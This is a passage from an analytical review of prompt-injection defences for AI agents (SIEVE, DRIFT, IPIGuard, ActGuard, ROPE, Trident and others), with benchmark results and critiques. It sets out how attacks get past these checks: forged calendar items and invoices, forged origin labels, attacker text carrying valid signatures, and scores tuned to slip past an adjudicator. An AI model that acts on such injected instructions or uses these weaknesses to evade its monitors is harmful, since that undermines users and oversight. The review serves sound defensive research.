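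| Make one of two payments that the graph allows at this point | Unresolved | The call could belong to either node |

A call that passes runs immediately. The graph records which calls have run, so it catches the repeated payment that PlanGuard's list would approve.

A false bill in the billing system would also pass, because the account number in the payment would match the one in the record. The billing system is more precise than a free-text email, but it is riskier here because the same number in an email would at least have gone to the second check.

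The comparison may also miss arguments that the agent adds. SIEVE checks the arguments that the graph specifies, and it tells the planner to leave out optional arguments with unknown values. On that description, an agent could add an extra recipient to a planned email without causing a mismatch, unless the software has a rule that the paper doesn't mention.

### How the second check scores a call

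Deviations and unresolved calls go to a second stage, which combines four numbers between 0 and 1:

score = 0.1 × semantic + 0.7 × causal + 0.1 × provenance + 0.1 × (1 − risk)

The semantic number measures how similar the user's request is to the agent's stated reason for the call. Provenance rates how reliable the source of the information is. Risk is a fixed rating for each tool, which is 1.0 for transferring money, 0.5 for sending an email and 0.1 for reading a file. The causal number comes from a language model, the adjudicator, which judges whether the call is necessary for the user's task.

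SIEVE approves a call that scores at least 0.8 and blocks one that scores 0.5 or less. It asks the user about anything in between. Here are two calls with the same invented values for the first three numbers:

| Part of the score | Value | Money transfer | File read |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 × semantic | 0.8 | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| 0.7 × causal | 0.9 | 0.63 | 0.63 |
| 0.1 × provenance | 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
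| 0.1 × (1 − risk) | Risk 1.0 or 0.1 | 0.00 | 0.09 |
| Total | | 0.76 | 0.85 |
| Outcome | | SIEVE asks the user | The call runs |

With these inputs, a transfer needs a causal number of about 0.96 to go through without a question, while a file read needs about 0.83.

The adjudicator's number has the most influence on the result. If it is above 5/7 (about 0.71), the causal part of the score alone exceeds 0.5, so SIEVE can't block the call. If it is below 5/7, the score stays below 0.8 even when the other three numbers are perfect, so SIEVE can't approve the call. Those three numbers only decide whether the user is asked a question. When Liang and colleagues removed the causal number and reweighted the rest, attack success in one AgentDojo test rose from 0.53% to 4.95%, and utility under attack fell from 82.51% to 66.49%.

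### The adjudicator reads what the attacker wrote

Like PlanGuard's list, the first version of the graph is made without sight of untrusted data, but the adjudicator may see some. It receives the user's request, the proposed call, the agent's reason and evidence from the run so far, which may include a poisoned email. Its instructions allow untrusted content to supply facts but not to authorise new goals, and labels show where each piece came from. The attacker's text can still mislead it, as it can PlanGuard's intent verifier.

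Calls that the adjudicator approves also go into the graph. Untrusted content can't change the graph directly, as the paper says, but an attacker who persuades the adjudicator to approve a call changes it indirectly. The agent is then working with a reference plan that the attacker helped to write. The isolation argument therefore covers only the graph that existed before the first tool call.

These additions made little difference. On AgentDojo, SIEVE with them had an attack success rate of 0.72% and a utility under attack of 86.47%, averaged over five runs. A single run without them gave 0.63% and 84.19%. The agent could already find its earlier actions in the history, so it gained little from also seeing them in the graph.

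SIEVE also drops PlanGuard's firm block on unlisted tools, so an unplanned email can go out if the adjudicator approves it. In return, SIEVE can handle a request like "Do what my landlord's email asks".

### DRIFT and IPIGuard handle the gaps differently

*DRIFT* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2025) also combines a plan with a model that judges departures from it. One of its three parts is a planner that reads only the request and writes the shortest sequence of tool calls that would do the job, plus a checklist for the arguments of each call. The checklist can require a value to come from an earlier step.

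A validator then compares the agent's calls with the plan. A call that departs from the plan may still run if its tool only reads information. If the tool changes data or contacts third parties, a language model judges whether the call fits the user's intention, and DRIFT adds approved calls to the plan. DRIFT refers other departures to the user, and the tests counted these referrals as refusals.

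The third part, the isolator, checks each tool output for instructions that conflict with the user's request and removes them before the agent stores the text. It can therefore stop some attacks that involve no tool call, such as an attempt to make the agent recommend a particular hotel.

An experiment on AgentDojo with GPT-4o-mini measured what each part adds:

| Version of DRIFT | Attack success | Clean utility |
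|---|---|---|
| No defence | 30.67% | 63.55% |
| Planner only | 2.14% | 43.22% |
| Planner and validator | 5.41% | 58.48% |
| Planner, validator and isolator | 1.35% | 57.29% |
| Isolator only | 8.96% | 61.49% |

The fixed plan stopped most attacks but lowered clean utility by about 20 percentage points. Letting a model approve departures from the plan recovered about 15 of those points but allowed some attacks to succeed again. The plan clearly added protection here. Zhang and colleagues, however, found that it added none to the isolator when attackers used only the tools a task needed.

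*IPIGuard* (An, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) is stricter. A planner draws a graph of tool calls and marks the arguments whose values aren't available yet. The agent follows the graph in order and fills in the missing values from earlier results. It may add calls that only read information, but not calls that change anything.

An injection could still corrupt a value that is filled in later, for example by directing a planned payment to the attacker. If the agent finds an instruction in a tool's output, IPIGuard has it propose a separate decoy call for that instruction and leave the planned call alone. IPIGuard never runs the decoy call but returns an invented result, so the agent treats the instruction as handled and fills in the planned payment correctly. In an AgentDojo test, adding the decoy reduced attack success from 4.77% to 0.64%.

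Reading isn't always harmless, though both systems treat it that way. An and colleagues say that some of the attacks that still succeed on AgentDojo only get the agent to visit a website the attacker named, with no real-world impact. But a web request can carry private data in its address, as in Dongol's Leaky Summariser.

IPIGuard also rejects some requests on principle. The paper argues that users should not ask an agent to do whatever a document says, such as paying the bills on a to-do list, because a planted instruction then looks just like the work the user wanted. The rule is defensible, but it excludes a lot of what people want agents to do.

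### AgentLure tests requests with gaps in them

*ARGUS* (Weng, Feng and colleagues, 2026) presents AgentLure, a benchmark in which every request leaves something for the agent to find out. A user might ask the agent to pay the latest electricity bill, while an attacker uses the same bill to obtain a second payment. Both payments use a tool the task needs, and the details of both come from the bill the user pointed to.

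The benchmark has ten tasks in each of four settings: banking, travel, office work and the messaging service Slack. Each task comes with eight kinds of attack, giving 320 cases. Some attacks target the agent's choice of tool, its arguments, a condition it checks or the evidence it weighs. Others corrupt its memory, a message from another agent, a multi-step workflow or a skill (saved instructions for a particular job).

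Four people who use agents for more than 20 hours a week wrote the cases. Two of the researchers checked them independently and sent 23 back for revision. The cases had more scrutiny than automatically generated ones would have had. However, each of the 40 tasks appears eight times, so the benchmark is less varied than 320 cases might suggest.

Liang and colleagues tested SIEVE and three other defences on AgentLure, with DeepSeek V4 Pro as the agent. ARGUS, the defence Weng's team published with the benchmark, traces each argument back through the run and checks whether harmless text alone would justify the action.

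| Defence | Attack success | Clean utility | Attacked utility | Tokens per clean task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33.1% | 100% | 47.5% | Not reported |
| SIEVE | 5.94% | 97.5% | 43.8% | 17,837 |
| DRIFT | 6.56% | 82.5% | 40.9% | 29,945 |
| IPIGuard | 2.81% | 42.5% | 27.2% | 21,209 |
| ARGUS | 9.69% | 90.0% | 39.1% | 21,545 |

SIEVE and DRIFT were about equally secure, with 19 successful attacks against SIEVE and 21 against DRIFT, but SIEVE had higher clean utility, completing 39 of the 40 tasks to DRIFT's 33. IPIGuard was the most secure but completed only 17. On AgentDojo, where most requests state what to do, IPIGuard had barely reduced clean utility, which was 67.01% against 68.04% for an undefended GPT-4o-mini. The models differ, but IPIGuard probably did poorly on AgentLure mainly because so many of the tasks are of the kind it rejects.

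SIEVE's figures come from its own developers, and a defence may do worse when others test it. In Weng and colleagues' own test with GPT-4o-mini, ARGUS had an attack success rate of 3.8%, compared with 9.69% in the table. DRIFT's results changed less, with 8.1% attack success and 80% clean utility in the earlier test.

On clean AgentLure tasks, SIEVE's first stage, which uses code to check calls against the plan, settled fewer than half of the monitored calls. The rest went to the second stage, where a model that reads untrusted data helped to decide them. That stage received an average of 2.05 calls per task, compared with 3.60 when the researchers sent it every monitored call. The code check reduced token use by about 11% and time by a quarter, with no loss of clean utility. The comparison doesn't show whether the code check also improved security, because the tests included no attacks.

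AgentDojo was much easier for SIEVE. With SIEVE, the attack success rate averaged 0.34% across four sets of fixed attack texts, compared with 11.99% for the undefended agent. The agent completed 85 of the 97 clean tasks (87.63%) with SIEVE and 87 without it.

An attacker who knew how SIEVE works did somewhat better on AgentLure. Liang and colleagues gave another model, Kimi K2.6, the scoring rules and a record of how SIEVE had handled each original attack, and let it revise each attack once. Attack success rose from 5.94% (19 cases) to 7.5% (24 cases). For the most successful kind of attack, it rose from 17.5% to 22.5%. These increases are small, but this attacker couldn't change the action it was aiming for or where the text appeared, and real attackers can try more than once.

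### The 19 attacks that succeeded

Liang and colleagues inspected all 19 successful attacks from the main test by hand. In every one, the user had asked the agent to carry out a task described somewhere else, such as in an email, calendar event, skill, workflow or document. The attacker had completely replaced the genuine description, so the agent never saw it.

In one case, the user asked the agent to follow the action item in a calendar event called "Introductory Meeting". The agent found the right event, but the attacker had replaced its description with an instruction to give an outsider edit access to a budget file. The adjudicator approved the action.

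SIEVE rates sharing a file at 0.7 for risk. For the call to reach 0.8, the causal number must have been at least 0.81, even with the most favourable other numbers. The adjudicator therefore rated it fairly likely that sharing the file was necessary for the user's task. This was reasonable on the evidence it had, because the user had asked for whatever the event said.

The graph couldn't help much either, because the request was action-open. The planner could write "read the event" but not the action described in the event, so the genuine action item would have caused a deviation just as the forged one did.

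The pattern of failures fits this explanation. No attack on the choice of tool, the arguments or a condition succeeded. One attack on the agent's reasoning succeeded, and one on its memory. The other 17 successful attacks used messages from other agents, skills and workflows, which exist to tell an agent what to do.

IPIGuard had no better evidence, but it must have stopped at least ten of the 19 attacks that got past SIEVE, because only nine attacks succeeded against it on the same 320 cases. However, it failed to complete 23 of the 40 tasks when there was no attack. It seems to have gained much of its security by not acting on outside instructions, whether or not they were genuine.

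### Why only outside evidence would help

The calendar case could arise in two ways. In one, the organiser wrote that the agent should share the budget file. In the other, an attacker replaced the organiser's text with that same instruction. The user's request, the graph, the event the agent retrieves and everything else in the run are identical in both. Any checker that relies only on this material must treat the two cases alike, so it cannot block the forged instruction without also blocking the genuine one.

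A more capable adjudicator would still have this problem. It might refuse a request to let an outsider edit a budget, or refer it to the user, because organisers rarely give outsiders that permission. That would stop some forgeries, but it would also block the occasional genuine request, and an attacker could respond by asking for something more ordinary.

Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026) make a general version of this argument in *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections*. An attacker can always make a false claim that would justify the action if it were true, such as that a manager has approved a refund. An agent that cannot check such claims must either accept them or reject true ones as well. They call the argument informal, and it applies only where the agent lacks independent evidence, so the title is more pessimistic than the argument justifies.

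Asking the user provides independent evidence only if the user knows the answer. The organiser could say what the event was supposed to contain, but the user may never have seen the original text. In the experiments, a language model played the user. It had read only the user's request, so it couldn't have recognised the forgery.

A label inside the message doesn't solve the problem, because the attacker can write the label too. *The Envelope Layer* (2026) compares such labels to forged email headers. In its experiments, Claude failed to refuse in 52% of cases with realistic forged labels, up from 13%, even though its standing instructions said that incoming content was untrusted. The paper concludes that a statement about a message's origin is evidence only if something outside the message confirms it, such as a digital signature or a verified account.

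*ROPE* (Ma, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) turns this into a working defence. Before the agent reads anything untrusted, ROPE, like SIEVE, records where each sensitive argument may come from. In SIEVE's graph, the source is a step in the plan, while ROPE's rules list sources whose identity or integrity the system can verify. A value may come from the user's request, an authenticated sender whom the user named, or protected records such as the user's completed transactions. Ordinary code then checks that the value appears in text from an accepted source.

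If the user asks the agent to do what Alice's email says, ROPE can tell a message sent from Alice's authenticated address apart from one that only contains her name. For the water bill, it could require the account number to appear in a message from Northside Water's verified address or in the record of last month's payment. In the calendar case, the user named an event but no author, so ROPE would probably block the sharing call, whether or not the request was genuine, unless the calendar stopped other people from changing the description. Blocking the call would prevent the attack, but somebody would still have to find out what the organiser wanted.

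Ma and colleagues add that the user must have authorised the source, even when its origin is verified. A company can put a valid signature on an advertisement, for example, but the user hasn't asked the agent to act on it.

An attacker's text can also carry a valid signature. *Instruction Self-Arbitration Is Not a Trust Boundary* (2026) describes a service that signs every document it collects, including those an attacker wrote. In one of the paper's tests, where no separate permission check covered the tool call, signed records containing an attacker's instructions led to the unwanted call in 38% of runs with GPT-4.1-mini and 100% with GPT-4.1-nano.

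Weng and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about ARGUS after a forged invoice got past it. The attacker's account was the only one in the evidence, so the payment followed from everything the agent had read. They recommend signed records, checks on who issued a document and comparisons with other records. For the calendar event, a signature from the calendar service would prove only that the text came from the calendar. To expose the forgery, the signature would have to identify who wrote the description, and the system would have to know whether that person was allowed to tell the agent to share the budget.

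## AgentDyn and ActGuard test plans on tasks that cannot be foreseen

SIEVE's planner can leave a value to fill in later, but it must name the tool calls in advance. This isn't always possible, even when the user has said exactly what they want, because the next step may depend on what happens during the task. Li, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *AgentDyn*, argue that earlier benchmarks hid this problem. By their count, only 6 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks require an agent to change its plan partway through. From the request "Pay the bill bill-december-2023.txt", a planner can predict that it needs one call to read the file and another to send the money. A defence can therefore score well by holding the agent to its first plan.

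The count depends on how data-dependent tasks are defined. *Trident* (2026), which presents a defence that allows replanning, counts 20 in AgentDojo, defining them as tasks where outside content can legitimately determine the agent's next action. Xiang and colleagues took their figure of 6 from AgentDyn, and the two papers share an author. On either definition, a planner that reads only the request can foresee the actions needed for most AgentDojo tasks.

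### What AgentDyn adds

AgentDyn has 60 tasks, 20 each in shopping, GitHub and daily life. Li and colleagues paired each task with nine or ten attacks, which gives 560 attack cases. An average task takes 7.1 steps across 3.17 applications, and the agent has about 33 tools. AgentDojo's averages are 3.5 steps, 1.4 applications and 20 tools.

Every task also includes at least one helpful third-party instruction that the agent must follow to finish. For example, it may have to follow an email's instruction to click a link to accept an invitation, or a shop website's instruction to verify the account before paying. Defences that treat every instruction in a tool's output as an attack do very badly on these tasks. With ProtectAI, a detector that screens tool outputs for injections, GPT-4o completed none of the 60 tasks.

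Li and colleagues placed the attacks where an outsider could plausibly write. On a web page, the injection appears in an advertising banner rather than in the owner's text, as it does in AgentDojo. A defence that checks where an instruction came from therefore has some chance of distinguishing the outsider's instructions from the owner's.

### An electricity bill in seven steps

The example below combines three obstacles that Li and colleagues list for the daily-life tasks: a bill behind a download link, a missing folder and a bank that verifies large payments. The user writes, "Pay this month's electricity bill."

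| Step | What the agent does | What comes back | Could a planner list this step from the request? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Searches the mailbox | An email with a link to the bill | Yes |
| 2 | Downloads the bill | An error, because the download folder doesn't exist | Only as a guess, since the bill could have been in the email |
| 3 | Creates the folder | Confirmation | No |
| 4 | Downloads the bill again and opens it | An account number and $620 due | Only as a guess |
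| 5 | Pays $620 | A notice that payments over $500 need verification, and that the bank has emailed a one-time password | Yes, without the payee and amount |
| 6 | Opens the new email | The password | No |
| 7 | Enters the password | The bank approves the payment | No |

A plan made in advance first fails at step 3. PlanGuard would block the agent from creating the folder, because its list includes no tool for doing so. A fixed program would fail at step 2 unless its author had anticipated the error. If the folder had existed, the plan would still have failed at step 6.

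AgentDyn's tasks need replanning mainly for reasons other than vague wording. Ma and colleagues graded the requests on their three-level scale and found 18 fully specified, 30 parameter-open and 12 action-open. The 18 fully specified requests state both the action and its arguments, yet Li and colleagues designed every task to need replanning. For example, a user can name the payee and the exact amount without knowing that the bank will ask for a password.

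Better documentation would prevent some of these failures. If the payment tool's description mentioned the $500 rule, an isolated planner could include the verification as a branch. But it couldn't include a branch for every website and error message.

The bank's notice also shows why a defence can't simply let the agent follow instructions like this one. Following it means fetching a password from the mailbox and entering it somewhere. A fraudster would ask for the same thing, so the notice is acceptable only because it comes from the bank.

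### Three defences that rely on the first plan

Li and colleagues tested three defences that depend on deciding early what the task needs. In Tool Filter, the simplest, a model picks the tools that seem relevant to the request, and the agent can use only those. CaMeL runs a program written from the request, and DRIFT checks tool calls against a plan that a model can extend. Each cell gives clean utility, attacked utility and attack success rate, in that order, as percentages.

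| Defence | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Claude Sonnet 3.5 | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53.3 / 55.5 / 37.8 | 51.7 / 57.0 / 20.6 | 60.0 / 55.4 / 11.9 | 10.0 / 6.2 / 11.9 |
| Tool Filter | 8.3 / 4.9 / 4.2 | 1.7 / 0.9 / 0 | 1.7 / 0.5 / 0 | 5.0 / 4.7 / 2.5 |
| CaMeL | 0 / 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 / 0 |
| DRIFT | 30.0 / 27.1 / 0.8 | 36.7 / 33.0 / 1.1 | 33.3 / 34.0 / 3.1 | 11.7 / 9.0 / 5.9 |

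Tool Filter removed tools that looked irrelevant at the start but were needed later, such as those for verifying an account. DRIFT did much better because it can allow departures from its plan, but with GPT-4o it still completed only 18 of the 60 tasks, compared with 32 without a defence. Several members of the AgentDyn team also developed DRIFT, so they had no obvious reason to make it look bad.

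Li and colleagues chose slightly older models because newer ones resist the standard attack text they used. Without a defence, that attack succeeded in 0.9% of runs with Claude Sonnet 4.5. DRIFT reduced this to 0.2%, but it also reduced clean utility from 71.7% to 28.3%. Against such weak attacks, the protection was hardly worth the loss of utility, though it might be against a stronger attacker. Attacks that Li and colleagues adapted by hand to AgentDyn's scenarios succeeded in 3.0% of runs with the same undefended model.

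The agents also often stopped to ask the user to confirm when they met something like a one-time password. Li and colleagues told them to continue without asking, so the table shows how the defences perform when nobody is available to help.

### Why CaMeL scored zero on everything

CaMeL completed no tasks and let no attacks through with any of the 12 models in the full results, so the attack success rate is little evidence of its security here. It would help to give the defended agent each attacker's goal as an ordinary user request, with no injection, as *Evolution Under Fire* (2026) does. If the agent can't send an email even when its user asks, its failure to send the attacker's email isn't evidence of a good defence.

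Li and colleagues attribute CaMeL's result to its fixed program, but CaMeL's policies may also have contributed. Ma and colleagues left CaMeL out of their own AgentDyn tests because it needs extensive policies for each group of tasks.

A breakdown of CaMeL's failures on another benchmark supports this suspicion. *Trident* introduces ReplanInject, a set of 45 tasks, in 43 of which part of the plan depends on content the agent reads. In clean runs, CaMeL completed 7.4% of the tasks with GPT-4.1 and 8.9% with Claude Sonnet 4.5. No attack succeeded. Across all 1,215 GPT-4.1 runs, clean and attacked, CaMeL completed 116. In 574 of the others, CaMeL's policy refused a call because it depended on untrusted data, even though the call carried nothing from the attacker. In another 377, the quarantined model failed to extract a value.

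Those two causes account for 951 of the 1,099 failures. To handle tasks like these, CaMeL would therefore need both programs that include the missing steps and policies that allow more of the data the tasks legitimately use.

### ActGuard predicts one step at a time

Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *ActGuard*, drop the whole-task plan. Whenever the agent chooses an action, it also names one to three tools it might plausibly need next. ActGuard doesn't forbid other tools. It uses the prediction to decide how to investigate the next action, in four steps:

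1. If the agent chooses a tool outside the prediction, ActGuard retrieves the five passages from earlier tool outputs that are most relevant to the action. It then calculates which of them pushed the agent towards this tool.
2. If the tool matches the prediction, ActGuard instead searches earlier outputs for the source of the arguments, such as an address or an account number.
3. A separate language model, the verifier, judges whether the passages contain an injection.
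4. If they do, ActGuard masks only those passages, and the agent chooses its action again from the cleaned history. The new action goes through the same checks.

The calculation in step 1 uses a small language model to estimate how likely each tool name is, given the request and the history H. Let ℓ(f, H) be the average log-probability per token of the tool name f. If f is the tool the agent chose and p is the most likely of the predicted tools, the score for a passage s is

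Δ(s) = [ℓ(f, H) − ℓ(f, H∖s)] − [ℓ(p, H) − ℓ(p, H∖s)]

where H∖s is the history with that passage masked. A positive score means that the passage favoured the chosen tool over the predicted one, and ActGuard sends it to the verifier.

Suppose ActGuard expected the agent to open a file, but the agent tries to send money after reading an advertisement. These log-probabilities are invented:

| Tool | With the advertisement | With it masked | Change due to the advertisement |
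|---|---|---|---|
| Send money (chosen) | −0.2 | −2.0 | +1.8 |
| Open a file (predicted) | −1.5 | −0.3 | −1.2 |

The score is 1.8 − (−1.2) = 3.0, so the advertisement goes to the verifier.

The bank's notice about the one-time password would probably get a positive score too, since it is the reason the agent opens the mailbox again. A positive score marks text that caused a departure, whether or not the text is malicious. The verifier, a language model that reads untrusted data, makes the decision that matters for security.

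### How well the two kinds of plan fit

Wang and colleagues compared step-by-step predictions with plans for the whole task, using three models. They report these percentages:

| Reference | Condition | GPT-4o-mini | Gemini 2.5 Flash | DeepSeek-V4-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole-task plan | No attack | 10.17% | 9.66% | 16.10% |
| Step-by-step prediction | No attack | 65.89% | 58.72% | 72.20% |
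| Whole-task plan | Under attack | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Step-by-step prediction | Under attack | 61.07% | 54.17% | 69.64% |

The paper doesn't define what counts as a match. It judges each kind of reference "at its intended granularity" and reports that whole-task plans "rarely match the trajectory" (the full sequence of the agent's actions). This probably means that a step-by-step prediction counts as correct if it includes the next tool, while a whole-task plan has to fit the entire run.

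If so, the two rows measure different things. A predictor that is right 65.89% of the time at each step would get seven steps in a row right only about 5% of the time if the steps were independent, which is lower than the 10.17% for whole-task plans. This is only a rough check, because the steps aren't independent and shorter runs are easier to match. But most of the gap could come from comparing one guess with a whole series of guesses, so the table doesn't show that predicting step by step makes a model better at planning. It does show that long plans rarely fit exactly, which is enough to explain why a strict defence interrupts so many tasks.

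The 0% under attack is harder to explain. Wang and colleagues attribute it to unseen tool results and injected text. But if a model writes the whole-task plan at the start from the request alone, an injection can't change the plan, only what the agent does afterwards, so the mismatch must come from the trajectory.

Successful hijackings can't fully explain the 0% either. The undefended DeepSeek agent carried out the attacker's goal in only 5.36% of runs, and it completed 67.68% of user tasks under attack, compared with 70.00% without an attack, so most of the runs that matched a plan before should still have matched. Perhaps the agents took small extra steps in response to injections they didn't fully obey, or the paper counted attacked runs differently. Whatever the reason, the 0% isn't evidence that attackers can rewrite a plan made in a clean context.

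### ActGuard's results

With GPT-4o-mini as the agent, ActGuard completed far more of AgentDyn's tasks than the other two defences:

| Defence | Clean utility | Attacked utility | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.67% | 35.36% | 51.07% |
| CaMeL | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| DRIFT | 18.33% | 19.11% | 3.57% |
| ActGuard | 48.33% | 47.50% | 2.14% |

One table in the paper labels these results as DeepSeek-V4-Flash, but the detailed results show they came from GPT-4o-mini. With DeepSeek, ActGuard's utility under attack was 57.50% and no attack succeeded.

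ActGuard and DRIFT differ little in security, with 12 and 20 successful attacks respectively in 560 runs. The difference in utility is large but depends on the benchmark. On AgentDojo, utility under attack was almost the same, at 59.85% for ActGuard and 57.85% for DRIFT. This supports the criticism that AgentDojo does not show how much utility a system loses by relying on an early plan.

Results with Gemini 2.5 Flash are less convincing. ActGuard appears to raise clean utility from 5.0% to 26.7%, but Li and colleagues measured 30.0% for the same model without a defence, so the 5.0% baseline probably reflects the test set-up.

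ActGuard's performance depends heavily on the model used as its verifier. With GPT-5-mini, 87.5% of the passages marked as injections were injections. With GPT-4o-mini, the share was 69.0%, and utility under attack fell by about half, to 23.96%, because ActGuard masked more text that the agent needed. The verifier's instructions include examples about downloading homework documents and receiving one-time passwords, which resemble AgentDyn's scenarios, so its accuracy may be lower on tasks that the instructions don't cover.

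Wang and colleagues also tried two attacks on ActGuard itself, one aimed at its limited search and one at the verifier. Neither raised the attack success rate, but both used fixed texts.

### A better fit, without the isolation

ActGuard's reference fits better because the agent makes it after reading tool outputs. But this also means that the context is no longer clean when the agent makes the reference, so an attacker who can influence what the agent does next may also influence what the agent expects to do after that.

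The predictions are still partly separated from untrusted data, because the agent predicts its next tool before the result of its current action arrives. The first action after a poisoned page loads is therefore compared with a prediction that the page couldn't have influenced. Later predictions come from an agent that has read the page. ActGuard instructs the agent to leave out tools that would only serve an unrelated goal found in outside content, but an agent that has already been misled may not comply.

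An experiment on the daily-life tasks suggests that predicted tool names give little protection on their own. When Wang and colleagues removed the search for the source of a tool's arguments, attack success rose from 3.0% to 24.5%. That search runs only when the agent's tool matches the prediction, so many attacks must have used a tool that the agent had predicted. The user's task may have needed the same tool in some cases, and the injection may have affected the prediction in others, but the experiment doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

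ActGuard also lacks PlanGuard's firm block on unlisted tools, because it allows an unexpected tool to run whenever the verifier finds nothing wrong. However, this lets the agent create the missing folder and fetch the bank's password.

### The dispute over replanning

In their position paper of March 2026, Xiang and colleagues argue that general-purpose agents have to replan. In one of their examples, an agent that must plot last week's sales calls the company's billing service and learns that the address it used has been replaced. A useful agent would look up the new address and adapt, but an agent that must follow its original plan will keep repeating the failed call.

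Branches can cover a few expected errors, but not a task like fixing a program that fails its tests. Each failure determines what the agent should inspect next, and each repair can produce a different failure. Permissions have the same problem. If a service crashes only when customers use it, the agent may discover while debugging that it needs to read an error log that nobody thought to include in its permissions.

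Xiang and colleagues concede that replanning lets untrusted data shape the plan again, which they call a "security paradox". They propose restricting what the model that approves a change can see and decide. The model would receive a structured record of the proposed change, such as the old and new addresses of the billing service, but no raw text from web pages or emails. Ordinary code would handle every check that doesn't need judgement, and the user would settle ambiguous cases.

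They aim to stop easy attacks and make the others harder, but don't expect perfect security. A sensible human assistant similarly ignores absurd instructions but might fall for a good phishing email. Willison's objection to a 95% catch rate applies to this aim. A structured record also wouldn't reveal that an attacker had forged the documentation giving the new address.

*Trident* provides evidence that careless replanning is dangerous. It tested Progent, whose rules change as a language model reads new tool outputs, so an attacker could influence the component that was supposed to limit the agent. On ReplanInject, between 7.0% and 41.8% of attacks succeeded, depending on the model, when the user approved every change to the rules. When the user rejected every request that showed the attacker's action, 5.8% to 11.9% still succeeded.

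*Trident*'s own system lets untrusted data affect the plan only through answers from a fixed set. The planner can ask a quarantined model whether an email contains an invoice, or which of three approved suppliers sent it, but it never reads the email. Software counts the information in each answer. A yes-or-no answer costs one bit, and a choice among three suppliers costs log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits. With a budget of β bits for answers and σ bits for signals such as a failed call, an attacker can choose among at most

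2^(β+σ)

different courses of action, if everything the attacker doesn't control stays the same. When both budgets are zero, there is only one course, as with a plan that the system fixes before reading anything. Each extra bit allows more adaptation and up to twice as many courses for the attacker to choose from.

The bound is loose in practice. A typical ReplanInject run used 19 to 26 bits for answers and 5 to 10 for signals. 24 bits allow almost 17 million courses of action, and 36 bits allow about 69 billion. The budgets were too high to stop any run, so *Trident* credits its results to hiding raw text from the planner, to policies written from trusted inputs alone, and to the user's review.

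Those results are still much better than CaMeL's on the same tasks. The system asked the user for approval about once per run. When the user approved every request, the system completed 54.2% to 74.2% of ReplanInject runs under attack across four models, and 3.4% to 4.8% of attacks succeeded. No attacks succeeded when the user rejected every request that showed the attacker's action.

The improvement was uneven. In the 18 tasks where the content determines which actions to take, the system completed only 22.0% to 41.4% of attacked runs. In a further three tasks, which were action-open (such as "do what this email says"), 13.9% to 27.8% of attacks succeeded when the user approved everything.

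## AutoDojo measures how risk grows as the request says less

The vaguer a request is, the more the task depends on outside content and, presumably, the more an attacker can control. Ma and colleagues tested this with AutoDojo. They sorted user tasks by how much each request leaves open, then measured how often attacks succeeded at each level.

AutoDojo tested ten defences with five main models on AgentDojo's banking, Slack and travel suites (each a group of tasks in one setting). These suites contain 57 user tasks, which make 389 cases when paired with the attackers' goals. It also tested two of the models on AgentDyn. Each case ran once with AgentDojo's fixed attack text and once with text that another language model had adapted to the defended agent. The adapting model had six rounds for each goal and was given only the number of successful attempts, not the defence in use or the user's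 request.

A real attacker could succeed more often than these tests show. Ma and colleagues required the adapted text to be new, even where the standard text worked better, so some adapted rates are lower than the standard ones. Doubling the number of rounds to twelve also raised attack success slightly against a filter called PIGuard, from 28.0% to 30.8%.

### Attack success at each grade

Ma and colleagues graded the tasks by hand, according to how much the request states. A fully specified request states the action and its arguments, or asks a fully defined question such as "What's my total spending in March 2022?" A parameter-open request states only the action, as in "Please pay the bill, like last month". An action-open request states neither, as when the user tells the agent to read a landlord's notices and follow the instructions in them.

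With no defence, the standard attack succeeded against GPT-4o-mini in 87.5% of action-open cases, 63.9% of parameter-open cases and 43.3% of fully specified ones. For Gemini 2.5 Flash the rates were 83.3%, 54.6% and 36.2%. The table gives the GPT-4o-mini results with and without a defence. Each cell shows the percentage success rate of the standard attack, then of the adapted one.

| Defence | Action-open | Parameter-open | Fully specified |
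|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.5 / 79.2 | 63.9 / 60.5 | 43.3 / 32.3 |
| PIGuard | 0 / 54.2 | 0 / 31.1 | 0 / 17.3 |
| ProtectAI | 12.5 / 45.8 | 8.8 / 18.5 | 3.1 / 3.9 |
| DataFilter | 16.7 / 54.2 | 16.4 / 38.2 | 4.7 / 20.5 |
| Progent | 8.3 / 8.3 | 8.0 / 10.1 | 8.7 / 3.1 |
| DRIFT | 0 / 4.2 | 3.8 / 8.0 | 0.8 / 3.9 |
| ROPE | 8.3 / 8.3 | 7.1 / 4.6 | 4.7 / 3.1 |

### How much of the gap comes from the wording

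Only four of the 57 AgentDojo tasks are action-open, and they produce 24 cases. The 87.5% rate is 21 of those 24, so one case changes it by about four percentage points. Ma and colleagues report no margins of error.

The grades are also spread unevenly across the suites. Three of the four action-open tasks are in Slack, which has no fully specified tasks, while 13 of the 17 fully specified tasks are in travel, which has no action-open ones. Slack was easier to attack than travel, for reasons that may be unrelated to wording. If every case had the average success rate for its suite, regardless of grade, GPT-4o-mini would still show rates of about 69% for action-open tasks and 49% for fully specified ones. The mix of suites alone would therefore produce a gap of 19 points, compared with the 44 measured. For Gemini, the mix accounts for about 20 of 47 points. Banking is the only suite with all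 three grades, and there Gemini's rates under the adapted attack still fell as the requests specified more, from 66.7% to 23.2% to 13.9%. But the 66.7% comes from one user task and nine attacks.

Sixteen of the 17 fully specified tasks only ask for information, such as the best-rated hotel within a budget. The exception is a task in which a user who has moved house supplies a new address, the landlord's account number and the rent. So comparing these tasks with the others partly compares looking something up with taking an action, which may be riskier however precisely the user words the request.

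Some of the grading is also debatable, as Ma and colleagues acknowledge. One request asks the agent to post a given message in the Slack channel "starting with External". The user has stated the action and the text, but the agent must look up the channel's full name, so AutoDojo counts the task as parameter-open. In the ROPE paper, which shares four authors with AutoDojo, Ma and colleagues count 25 fully specified, 26 parameter-open and 6 action-open tasks in the same three suites. AutoDojo counts 17, 36 and 4, so the two papers must grade at least ten tasks differently.

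I think the wording probably matters, since more than half of the gap remains after allowing for the mix of suites. The percentages make the size of its effect look much more certain than it is.

### Filters that seemed to close the gap

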